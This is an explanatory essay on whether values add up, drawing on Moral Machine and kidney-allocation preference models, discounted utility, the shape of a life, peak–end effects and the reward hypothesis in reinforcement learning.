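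Desert might be a better explanation, but we would have to test it in cases where what a person deserves doesn't match their character. Suppose a vicious man has spent years in prison for a crime somebody else committed, and now deserves some happiness. The scores above make his happiness worth −7 + 2 + 6 = 1 and his continued unhappiness worth −7, so making him happy is an improvement of 8, as it would be for a virtuous person. Someone who thinks his happiness still makes things worse cannot accept those scores. If virtue, happiness and desert can all vary independently, there are eight possible situations and only four numbers to choose. Once we have fitted four suitably chosen situations, the scores for the other four are predictions.

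## Moral weights learned from people's choices

We chose the scores for virtue and happiness to fit four situations. Researchers can instead estimate scores from thousands of choices people have made and check whether the resulting sum predicts new choices. They have done this with a survey about driverless cars and studies of who should receive a donated kidney.

### Dilemmas for driverless cars

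The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. The groups were made up of twenty kinds of characters, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. Visitors from over 200 countries made about 40 million decisions.

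Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled these choices with a weighted sum. They first translate the characters into features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor, and three people crossing on red count as three units of lawbreaking. They then multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, which gives each outcome a score. If U is the score for swerving minus the score for staying on course, the probability that a person chooses to swerve is

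P = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Each option's score is a sum over people and their features, so a second girl adds as much as the first, and being a doctor adds as much to a woman's score as to a man's.

In the model, each respondent has their own weights, which vary around an average for their group, so a few answers are enough for a rough estimate. The model used each person's first eight answers to predict the other five, and did so better than three simpler models. People also took longer over dilemmas where the model put the probability of either choice near 50%. But the simpler models were weighted sums too, so the comparison could not show whether a sum was the right form. Researchers still use weighted sums. For example, *Where Should Society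 Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each of 137 countries by 24 such weights.

### What the sum missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared a sum with a neural network that could represent interactions, using 15 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should hit. The sum had 22 adjustable numbers: a weight for each kind of character, a penalty for having to swerve, and a penalty for a group that was crossing illegally. The neural network had over 3,000 and could combine the same information in almost any way.

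On new dilemmas, the sum predicted 75.6% of choices and the network 76.8%. Even a table of the majority's choice in every dilemma would get only 80.4% right, because people disagree. The network needed a great deal of data to outperform the sum, and did worse with small datasets.

Even a gap as small as 1.2 percentage points could hide large errors in particular dilemmas. Researchers usually look for such errors among the largest *residuals*, the differences between a model's predictions and the data. In a dataset this big, though, the largest residuals are mostly flukes. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people made that choice.

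Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the sum's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw data. The network also makes errors, but if they are smaller than the noise in the data, a large disagreement between the two models probably reflects a fault in the sum. The table shows some of the disagreements listed in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study. In each case, the car is heading for someone crossing illegally and could swerve into someone crossing legally.

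| Crossing illegally | Crossing legally | People who saved the first | Sum's prediction | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Old woman | Cat | 67% | 31% | 62% |
| Boy | Old man | 65% | 35% | 66% |

The additive model applied the same penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally in every dilemma, which is a statistical version of the additive fallacy. Together, the two penalties exceeded the extra weight it gave to a pregnant woman over a cat. But most people chose to save the human regardless of who was breaking the law.

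Agrawal and colleagues added a term to the model for each of six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, fat against fit, male against female, high status against low, and more lives against fewer. The survey's designers had built these contrasts into the dilemmas without telling participants. The six terms raised accuracy to 76.0%, and after three more rounds of additions the model matched the network's 76.8%.

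According to Agrawal and colleagues, these terms are at least as complex as twenty-way interactions. To tell whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, we have to check for every kind of character. A search that started from all combinations of two or three inputs never got above 75.9%. Testing the sum by looking for interactions between pairs of features would have revealed little wrong with it.

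### Interactions in a crowd

These models describe the choices of a crowd, which can show interactions between factors even if each person in it simply adds the factors up. Suppose half of people care only about saving the younger group and half only about saving the law-abiding group, and that each person tosses a coin when the groups don't differ in what that person cares about. If the groups differ only in age, 75% save the younger one. If they differ only in legality, 75% save the law-abiding one. By the formula above, each advantage is worth a lead of 1.1, so 90% should save a group with both advantages, but in this example everyone does.

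One of Agrawal and colleagues' findings avoids this problem. When the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, 66% of people saved her rather than an old woman. When another woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's group. In their original sum, the two added women cancel out whatever weights each person uses, so the percentage should stay the same.

A different sum, which penalises each lawbreaker separately as Kim and colleagues do, could explain the fall, because the woman who joins the girl is also crossing illegally. But that sum also predicts that adding the women will raise the girl's percentage when the old woman's side is crossing illegally, and in that case it fell slightly, from 89% to 87%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who cross illegally, but not if an adult is with them.

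They tested this idea in a preregistered experiment. The extra adults made a significant difference in three of the four cases where they had predicted one, and no significant difference in seven of the other eight. But in the published figures for the illegal crossings, people saved the child more often with the adult present (71% compared with 64% in one case). This is the opposite of the survey result, so the columns may be swapped.

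Another of their experiments included cases where the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally. In these cases, 89% of people would save an ordinary man over a dog, but only 65% would save a criminal over a dog. This result alone is compatible with a sum, since criminals could have a lower weight.

Interactions are harder to find in one person's choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that adding second-order terms to a linear model helped for only 1 of 200 people in the Moral Machine data. Most people may add up their moral weights, or they may have given too few answers for interactions to be detected.

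### Choosing who gets a kidney

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined they were helping a hospital design rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, thinking aloud and explaining their choices. The patients in the first pair differed in two features that the participant had called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and described patients by six features: years of life gained, dependants, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

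Ten participants applied thresholds or other non-linear rules to features. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependants, and seven tended to ignore differences that seemed small. Two thought dependants mattered only if the dependants, or the patient, were young. In difficult cases, eight based their choice on a single prominent feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals.

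Keswani and colleagues then showed participants descriptions of five strategies. Most said the closest to their own was weighing the features and adding or comparing the weights, but they could give only relative weights. The reasons people gave during the comparisons are probably better evidence of how they decided than the strategies they chose afterwards. But the two shared pairs came from an earlier study where people often changed their answers to them, so the interviews may exaggerate how much people rely on special rules in easier cases.

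### When a threshold breaks the sum

Keswani and colleagues say that thresholds violate the additivity assumption of linear models. In the sense of additivity used so far, whether a threshold does so depends on what it applies to.

Suppose someone cares whether a patient has any dependants but not how many, and always prefers more years of life gained if nothing else differs. This person makes two choices.

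| Patient chosen | Patient passed over | What a linear score requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dependant, 10 years gained | No dependants, 13 years gained | A dependant is worth more than 3 years |
| 1 dependant, 12 years gained | 2 dependants, 10 years gained | A dependant is worth less than 2 years |

No pair of weights meets both requirements, so a linear score must misrank at least one pair of patients. But an additive score can still rank both pairs correctly. If having any dependants is worth 5 points and each year is worth 1, the chosen patients score higher, by 15 to 13 and by 17 to 15. The threshold makes the score nonlinear, but it is still additive because the points for dependants don't depend on the patient's other features.

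If, however, having a dependant strengthens a young patient's claim but makes no difference to an older patient's, no change of scale can turn the strength of a claim into a sum of a score for age and a score for dependants. The same is true of the minimum of two numbers, which can't be rescaled into a sum of a score for each.

Ignoring small differences can cause even more trouble. Suppose someone chooses the patient who has waited longer if the waiting times differ by more than three years, and otherwise the patient who would gain more years of life.

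| Patient | Years waiting | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 20 |
| Y | 3 | 15 |
| Z | 5 | 10 |

X beats Y, and Y beats Z, because the waiting times in each pair are only two years apart. But Z beats X, because Z has waited four years longer. No score of any kind can reproduce this cycle. One participant described a similar rule, in which the number of dependants mattered only if the years of life gained were close.

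### Models that edit before adding

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed models that can represent some of these rules. The model first replaces each feature's value with a learned score. The scores can level off, so that two dependants count no more than one. The model then adds up the scores and converts the difference between the two patients' totals into a probability. The scores for one feature can also depend on another, so that years of life, for example, are scored differently for patients with and without dependants.

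Cousins and colleagues prove when the version without context is enough. They consider a patient and two variants, each with a different single feature changed. They require that the probabilities of preferring the original patient to each variant always determine the probability of preferring it to a patient with both changes. Given this requirement and some further conditions, including a weak form of transitivity, the model must be a sum of one score per feature. Thresholds on single features satisfy the requirement. If the requirement fails only for changes to the context features, a separate sum applies for each context.

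They tested the models on two existing sets of kidney choices, one from 15 people and one from 40, who had each made more than 300 choices on average. They also simulated five decision makers who followed rules like those from the interviews. For each person, they fitted the models to 70% of the choices and used them to predict the rest.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
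| Linear score (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Edit, then add | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the linear score did about as well as the new model, which could represent thresholds and interactions. The new model had a clearer advantage with simulated decision makers, but Cousins and colleagues had programmed them to use such rules. The researchers also left out the context feature for these simulations, so the model that beat the linear score was also a sum.

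Thresholds were hard to detect in the real data because the number of dependants could only be 0, 1 or 2. With three values, a threshold and a straight line differ only in where they place the middle one. In the new model for one participant, years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants, which is an interaction. But that model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, compared with 76% for the linear score, and this difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

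Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, found a similar result for heart transplants. They asked each participant about 40 questions about the goals of a transplant system, such as reducing deaths on the waiting list, and fitted a linear score with a weight for each goal. Language models that also received participants' written explanations predicted participants' choices no better than the linear score did. This is some evidence for linearity, though a better method might still find patterns that the language models missed.

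Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that finding the best outcome for people with arbitrary increasing utilities can require information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. By their measure, which assumes that the linear score is right, current US policy achieves 66% of the best possible score, and a policy optimised for the fitted weights achieves 95%.

### Repairing the sum

One response to these failures is to keep the sum and add features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that a quadratic utility is still linear in a longer list of features that includes the squares. The improved Moral Machine model is also a weighted sum over a longer list. This is a redescription, but a useful one, because the new features improved predictions for dilemmas not used in fitting. Still, "humans against animals" describes a whole dilemma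 rather than either group, so how much a woman adds to her group's claim still depends on who is on the other side.

Sums are also easy to inspect. The United States now ranks candidates for lung transplants by a weighted sum of their attributes, so in principle we can see how much each attribute contributes. A longer list of features makes this harder. In Agrawal and colleagues' final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. The preference for humans is instead spread across several overlapping terms, so we can't read it off any single weight.

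A third defence of sums is that people whose choices don't fit one may be taking shortcuts. If someone ignores waiting times only to make a hard choice manageable, a sum might be closer to what they would want on reflection. Cousins and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. But some participants in the interviews had reasons for their thresholds. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

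We could often tell a shortcut from a value by making the choice simple enough that nobody needs a shortcut. Suppose two patients are identical except that one has one dependant and the other has three. Someone who thinks it matters only whether a patient has dependants, not how many, will be indifferent, while someone who was simplifying will choose the patient with three. We could run the same test with two patients who differ only by two years in waiting time. We could also show people a circle like the one above and ask which of their three choices they would take back.

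Repeating questions would help separate settled rules from noise. The people in the two kidney datasets saw six pairs of patients repeatedly over ten days, but Cousins and colleagues removed these pairs before fitting their models. But a habit can be as stable as a value, so people would also need a chance to think about their reasons. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions as they talked.

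## A life as a sum of moments

A linear score for kidney patients gives the same number of points for every extra year of life, whatever happens in that year. Economists usually let the value of a year vary and give later years less weight, but they still add up the values.

### Discounted utility

The standard model is *discounted utility*, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. It gives a stream of consumption c₁, c₂, c₃, … the value

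u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

Here u is the utility of one period's consumption and δ is a discount factor, like the one used in the return in reinforcement learning. If δ is 0.9, a pleasure worth 10 today is worth 9 if it comes one period later and 8.1 if two periods later. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that the model reduces all of people's motives for caring about timing to a single number. Samuelson thought it described people poorly, and Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, quote him as calling the assumption "completely arbitrary".

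Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, justified discounting with axioms about preferences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, identify two central ones:

- *Independence*: if two streams are the same from the third period onwards, their ranking doesn't depend on what those later periods contain.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams have the same first period, we can drop it and move everything else forward by one period without changing their ranking.

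Independence covers only the first two periods, but stationarity extends it to periods 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, so by Gorman's result every group of periods is separable. Debreu's theorem then allows value to be written as a sum, in which each period could still have its own utility function. But dropping a shared first period must preserve the ranking, so the functions for periods 2, 3 and 4 must match those for periods 1, 2 and 3, up to a constant factor δ. Bleichrodt and colleagues also require that the very distant future make little difference, which keeps δ below 1.

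Impatience therefore follows from the axioms. This matters ethically if the periods are generations. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* notes that without discounting, we could justify destroying one generation to give every later generation a tiny gain, because infinitely many generations would benefit.

A person can satisfy either of the two central axioms without the other. Suppose someone divides the utility of anything t days away by 1 + t. They would choose 2 units of utility today over 3 tomorrow, because 3 tomorrow is worth only 1.5. But they would choose 3 units in 31 days over 2 in 30 days. Value is still a sum, but the preferences aren't stationary, and the person will change their mind when day 30 arrives.

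Suppose instead that the value of a stream is today's consumption plus a fraction of the value of the rest. The fraction is 0.9 if today's consumption is 0, 0.8 if it is 1, and 0.6 if it is 2.

| First two days | Followed by 0 every day | Followed by 1 every day |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 0 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 1, then 1 | 1.8 | 5 |

These preferences are stationary, because improving the rest of the stream always improves the whole. But the ranking of the first two days depends on what follows, so value isn't a sum over days.

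Bleichrodt and colleagues consider stationarity the most empirically critical of the assumptions. Its failures have led economists to replace constant discounting with other patterns of weights, but those failures are not evidence against adding up moments.

### One toss or many

Sargent and Stachurski give an example that does test the sum. You take a job for life, and each day's pay entirely determines what you consume that day. Your employer offers two ways of setting your pay:

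- A single coin toss on your first day. Heads gives you $10,000 a day for life, and tails gives you $1 a day for life.
- A fresh toss every day, for $10,000 or $1.

Many people would strongly prefer the second option, since the first carries a 50% chance of lifelong destitution. But anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be indifferent. Write Cₜ for the pay on day t, E for an expected value, and discount from the first day:

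1. Each option is worth E[δu(C₁) + δ²u(C₂) + …].
2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on one another. So each option is worth δE[u(C₁)] + δ²E[u(C₂)] + ….
3. On any given day, both options offer an even chance of $10,000 or $1. So E[u(Cₜ)] is ½u(10,000) + ½u(1) for every day under both options. Call this number ū.
4. Both options are therefore worth δū + δ²ū + …, which equals δū/(1 − δ).

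A more cautious utility function doesn't help, because it lowers ū equally for both options. The second step removes any concern about whether the bad days come together. Harsanyi's argument similarly removed any concern about whether different people's bad luck comes together. Egalitarians objected because they want people's luck to coincide, whereas someone who prefers the daily toss wants the luck of different days not to coincide.

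The daily toss may appeal to us partly because we ignore the terms of the example. If you could save, you could spend money from the good days on the bad ones, and even an additive evaluator would prefer the daily toss. Hunger also builds up, so a tenth day on $1 is much worse than a first. We could still add up the days' utilities if we included hunger in the description of each day, but a day's utility would then depend on more than that day's pay.

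### The shape of a life

*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) describes the hypothesis that a life is better, roughly, when well-being rises over time than when it falls. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, then leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. Even if each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, Velleman thinks most people would consider the first life better.

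This comparison rules out a plain sum but not a weighted one. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that what happens late in life counts for more, and if later years have twice the weight of earlier ones, the improving life comes out better. Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. He imagines a politician who must choose whether to have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. But the politician would care whether those years completed a long rise or came before a fall.

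Velleman also objects that if a life's value were a sum, a happy childhood would permanently add to the total. But when we read the opening chapters of a biography, we don't think the subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

He thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are related, and that a story of ambitions pursued and fulfilled may be better than one of ambitions dropped and replaced. The table gives made-up values for four lives that contain the same amount of well-being at every moment.

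| | Later success in politics | Later success in business |
|---|---|---|
| Early struggles in politics | 10 | 7 |
| Early struggles in business | 7 | 10 |

After a struggle in politics, success in politics is worth 3 more than success in business, but after a struggle in business it is worth 3 less. No weighted sum over the years can reproduce this reversal in preference.

Later events can therefore change what earlier ones contribute to the value of a life. In another of Velleman's examples, ten troubled years of marriage are followed either by divorce and a happy remarriage or by happiness with the same partner. The days are equally good in both lives, but the troubled years are wasted in the first and help bring about the later happiness in the second. Velleman argues that a person's well-being at a given time depends only on facts about that time, so the later happiness does not make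 those ten years any less miserable. He concludes that people have two separate interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life.

The dispute affects decisions about when to die. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, a few more good weeks always improve it. Velleman thinks a person may reasonably decline those weeks because an earlier death would give the life a better ending.

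### Can moments absorb the story?

One reply is that an upward trend is only a means to other goods. Heathwood notes that such a trend tends to be very useful, and that this might be enough to explain our intuitions. During the hard years, people whose lives are improving can look forward to something better, and later they can look back with satisfaction. Anticipation and memory are experiences that occur at particular moments, so a sum can include them. A later work, also called *Well-Being and Time*, takes this view. It holds that the value of a life is the total good in it minus the total bad, and that narrative matters only when it affects experience.

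Velleman stipulates that his two lives are equal after we have counted all such feelings. A defender of the sum has to say that we can't really imagine this, and that our preference still reflects the pride or regret we expect the two people to feel. This is hard to settle, because the defender can always doubt that we have imagined the lives as Velleman stipulates them.

Achievement is a better candidate than feeling. Winning office after years of work in politics is an achievement in a way that winning it by luck is not, and we could count that achievement as a good the politician has at the time of the victory. If we add 3 to the value of the later years whenever they fulfil the earlier ambition, we get exactly the values in the table.

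*Weighing Goods* discusses what Broome calls the principle of temporal good, by which two lives are equally good for a person if they contain the same good at every time. Counting achievement in this way protects the principle, just as counting unfairness as a harm protected Harsanyi's premises. But the score for the later years now depends on what happened in the earlier ones, so the interaction remains. The defence also conflicts with Velleman's view that present well-being depends only on the present. That view seems plausible for pain but less so for achievement, since nobody can tell from a single moment whether a victory was earned.

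### Choosing a sequence

Psychologists have studied similar preferences on a smaller scale. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to choose between plans for five Saturday nights.

| Plan | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | Home | French | Home | Home | 88% |
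| C | French | Home | Home | Home | Lobster | 51% |
| D | Home | Home | French | Home | Lobster | 49% |

"French" and "Lobster" are dinners at fancy restaurants. The visitors chose between A and B, then between C and D. The fifth Saturday is the same within each pair, so if value is a weighted sum, anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C, whatever the weights. Since 88% chose B and 51% chose C, at least 39% of the visitors must have chosen both. These inconsistencies are within individuals, so they can't come from combining people with different weights, as some of the interactions in the Moral Machine data could.

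Loewenstein and Prelec explain the pattern with two motives, a liking for improvement and a liking for spreading good things out. At each point in a sequence, they calculate a shortfall, which is how much less enjoyment a person has had so far than if the total had been spread evenly. The shortfall is negative if the person is ahead. The model rewards improvement by adding a bonus proportional to the sum of the shortfalls, and discourages uneven spreading by subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The table applies the model to a shorter version of the example with three weekends, where dinner at home is worth 0, French 1 and lobster 2. The bonus rate is 0.1 and the penalty rate is 0.2.

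| Sequence | Total | Shortfalls after weekends 1 and 2 | Bonus | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −0.67, −0.33 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Home, French, home | 1 | 0.33, −0.33 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Home, French, lobster | 3 | 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Only the penalty makes the value non-additive. Someone who cared about improvement but not about spreading would still add up the value of each weekend, giving later ones more weight, as Slote does with later years. The many studies in which people prefer improving sequences are therefore evidence against impatience, but not against additivity.

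In a larger test, 52 people rated all 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The fitted model showed a preference for improvement in 77% of participants and a preference for spreading in 67%. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.38 for discounted utility. The correlation for discounted utility fell to 0.08 when Loewenstein and Prelec prevented it from giving later weekends more weight.

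Another study, of 57 people, tested separability directly. It compared how people ranked the same patterns of four weekends when the remaining weekend was boring and when it was very enjoyable. If value were a sum, the average ranks would be the same. They differed in the direction the model predicted in 29 of 36 comparisons, including 13 of the 14 with a statistically significant difference.

### Remembering pain

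In an experiment published in 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied how people judge experiences afterwards. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

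The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. The students' choice fits the *peak–end rule*, that people judge an episode by the average of its worst moment and its last. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6 over the next 30 seconds. Summed over each second, the pain is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one, but the peak–end scores are 8 and 7.

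Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in 154 patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgments closely followed their pain at its peak and at the end, but had almost no relation to how long the procedure took, which ranged from four minutes to over an hour. Kahneman calls this *duration neglect*. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end of half the procedures, which prolonged the discomfort but made the final moments milder. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

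A natural explanation for the cold-water result is that the students misremembered the pain. They presumably wanted less pain, but chose the trial with more because they remembered it as less bad. If so, the result is a reason to distrust their judgments of the whole, but not to think that the value of the whole differs from the sum. We could test this explanation by telling people that the long trial is the short trial plus 30 seconds of extra pain. If they still chose the long trial, they would seem to value a better ending for its own sake.

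Memory can't explain everything, though, because the museum visitors were choosing between future dinners and had nothing to misremember. Loewenstein and Prelec also cite work by Varey and Kahneman on periods of discomfort lasting 2 to 20 minutes. People's preferences were insensitive to duration and sometimes favoured an option that was worse by every measure. The same doubt about ratings of a whole sequence applies when people judge recordings of an AI system's behaviour.

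Choices about the future can also mislead because they can depend on how the options are described. Loewenstein and Prelec asked Harvard students who preferred French food to Greek whether they would rather have a French dinner in one month or in two, and 80% chose the earlier date. But when the students chose between a French dinner followed by a Greek one or the reverse, 57% put the French dinner second. The pattern was the same when dinner at home, which most students would have been eating anyway, replaced the Greek dinner. If reminding students of the other evening changes their choice, it is hard to say which choice reflects what they value.

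Preferring a mild ending can also be sensible when the value of a life is the sum of its moments. A colonoscopy lasts minutes, but a bad memory of it can last for years and put someone off their next screening. The patients who had the longer procedure were slightly more likely to come back for another.

### Planning without a sum

Giving up the sum doesn't have to mean giving up consistent plans. *Recursive preferences* calculate the value of a life from today's consumption and the value of the rest of it, but allow other ways of combining them than a discounted sum. One version, *risk-sensitive preferences*, replaces the expected value of the future, E[V], with

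(1/θ) ln E[exp(θV)],

where V is the value of the future and a negative θ expresses caution. Consider a two-day version of the coin example in which a good day is worth 1, a bad day is worth 0, θ is −1 and there is no discounting. Both options have an expected total of 1. But a single toss for both days is worth 0.57 on this measure, and a toss each day is worth 0.76. The single toss is worse because it makes the total more uncertain.

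*Epstein–Zin preferences*, which economists often use to study asset prices, have separate parameters for how much a person dislikes gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In discounted utility, the curvature of u determines both. But if nothing is uncertain, Epstein–Zin and risk-sensitive preferences both rank streams exactly as a discounted sum does. They can explain a preference for the daily coin toss, but not the museum visitors' dinners or the value of a life's shape.

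For those, the evaluation has to depend on the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives axioms for such preferences over a finite number of periods. Under the axiom that keeps plans consistent, if two plans have the same consumption today and one will be at least as good as the other tomorrow, whatever happens in between, that plan must be at least as good today.

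Planning is difficult because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with time. Haskell therefore treats two histories as the same if they leave the person in the same physical situation, are equally good whenever the same plan follows them, and remain equivalent whenever the same next step follows them. The planner then needs to remember only which group the actual history belongs to. Haskell proves that no smaller memory would suffice, and that under some further conditions a plan based on this memory is as good as one based on the full history.

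Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its total pleasure. Someone who has had no pleasure so far prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3, because the expected values are 1 and 0.87. Someone who has already had 5 prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of 2.53 against 2.45. The past affects the choice only through its total, so a person who had 5 and then 0 can plan in the same way as one who had 2 and then 3.

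People with other preferences need to remember different things. Someone who shares Velleman's view of a good life would have to remember which ambitions they had pursued and what they had sacrificed for them, while someone who follows the peak–end rule needs to remember only the worst pain so far. The second person can plan consistently and will still choose the extra 30 seconds in cold water every time.

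## The reward hypothesis

Samuelson doubted that people value their lives as a discounted sum of moments, but many reinforcement learning researchers have been more confident that a sum can represent the goals of the agents they build. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. If he is right, someone who wants an agent to pursue a goal only has to find the right reward for each step.

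John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an artificial intelligence.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, had already called time-separability, the assumption behind such sums, "restrictive". Its example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a lab. The user might want the lab tidy as soon as possible after 9:00, or want mail never to wait for more than ten minutes. The robot's *state* is its description of the present situation. If the state covers only the robot's location, the mess in the lab and whether there is mail, it is the same whether a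 letter arrived a minute ago or an hour ago, so any score based on the present state is also the same. The survey adds that separability depends on the representation. A designer can restore it by adding the clock time and the mail's waiting time to the state, but the robot then has more states to deal with.

### From preferences to rewards

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) examines when preferences over trajectories allow a reward for each step. It starts with preferences over gambles whose prizes are trajectories, then adds conditions one at a time. The table lists these conditions and one from Bowling and colleagues, roughly from weakest to strongest. In each formula, r, m and γ depend only on the first step.

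| Condition | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any number |
| Memorylessness | r + m × utility of what follows, with m above 0 |
| Temporal indifference | r + γ × utility of what follows, with γ from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r + utility of what follows |
| Path-obliviousness | Score of the last state − score of the first |

The expected utility condition consists of the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and must not jump as probabilities change. They must also satisfy *independence*, which means that someone who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after we mix both with the same chance of some third outcome. These axioms guarantee a score for each complete trajectory, but they don't relate the scores of trajectories that share steps.

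Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate one of these axioms, independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can, provided that it expects no more than one complaint a day. A fast route brings 10 deliveries and 2 complaints, and a slow route brings 6 deliveries and 1 complaint, so the firm chooses the slow one. Now suppose there is an even chance that a storm will cancel the day's work. The fast route now has an expected 5 deliveries and 1 complaint, which is within the limit, while the slow one has only 3 expected deliveries, so the firm switches to the fast route. Because the storm affects both routes equally, no scores for trajectories can produce both choices.

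### Ignoring the past

Memorylessness means that the ranking of two possible futures from the same state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a hiker can reach a junction by a smooth path or a rough path that leaves them with a sore ankle. From the junction, they can walk to a viewpoint worth 6 or a café worth 2. The sore ankle has a value of −2 and halves the value of whatever comes next.

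| Way to the junction | Viewpoint | Café | Gain from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Rough path | −2 + 3 = 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 |

The hiker prefers the viewpoint in both cases, so they can choose it without thinking about the path. But the gains differ, so the two-by-two test shows an interaction of 2.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences always take this form, with a reward r (here −2 for the rough path) and a multiplier m (here ½). Because the preferences are memoryless, putting the rough path before every future doesn't change the ranking of all gambles over those futures. Expected-utility scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the utility of a future after the rough path must be a constant plus a positive multiple of its utility without the path.

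We now need only two numbers per step, instead of one for every trajectory. The agent can also choose its best action from the present state alone, because the past only adds a constant and rescales what is left. (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note the similarity to Koopmans's stationarity.)

### Discounting

Bowling and colleagues' axiom of *temporal γ-indifference* covers multipliers between 0 and 1, which include the usual discount factors. In the simplest case, γ is 1. Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting a concert or a sandwich, and has to queue before one of them. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which one it has to queue for, even if the concert is much better, because it will spend the same time queueing on average.

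An impatient agent would rather delay the sandwich than the concert. Suppose the concert is worth 10, the sandwich 1 and the queue 0, with a γ of 0.9. At even odds, delaying the sandwich gives an expected utility of (10 + 0.9)/2 = 5.45, and delaying the concert gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Under the axiom, the delayed prize instead has a probability of 10/19 and the other prize 9/19, which offsets the difference. Both arrangements are then worth 99/19, or about 5.2, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

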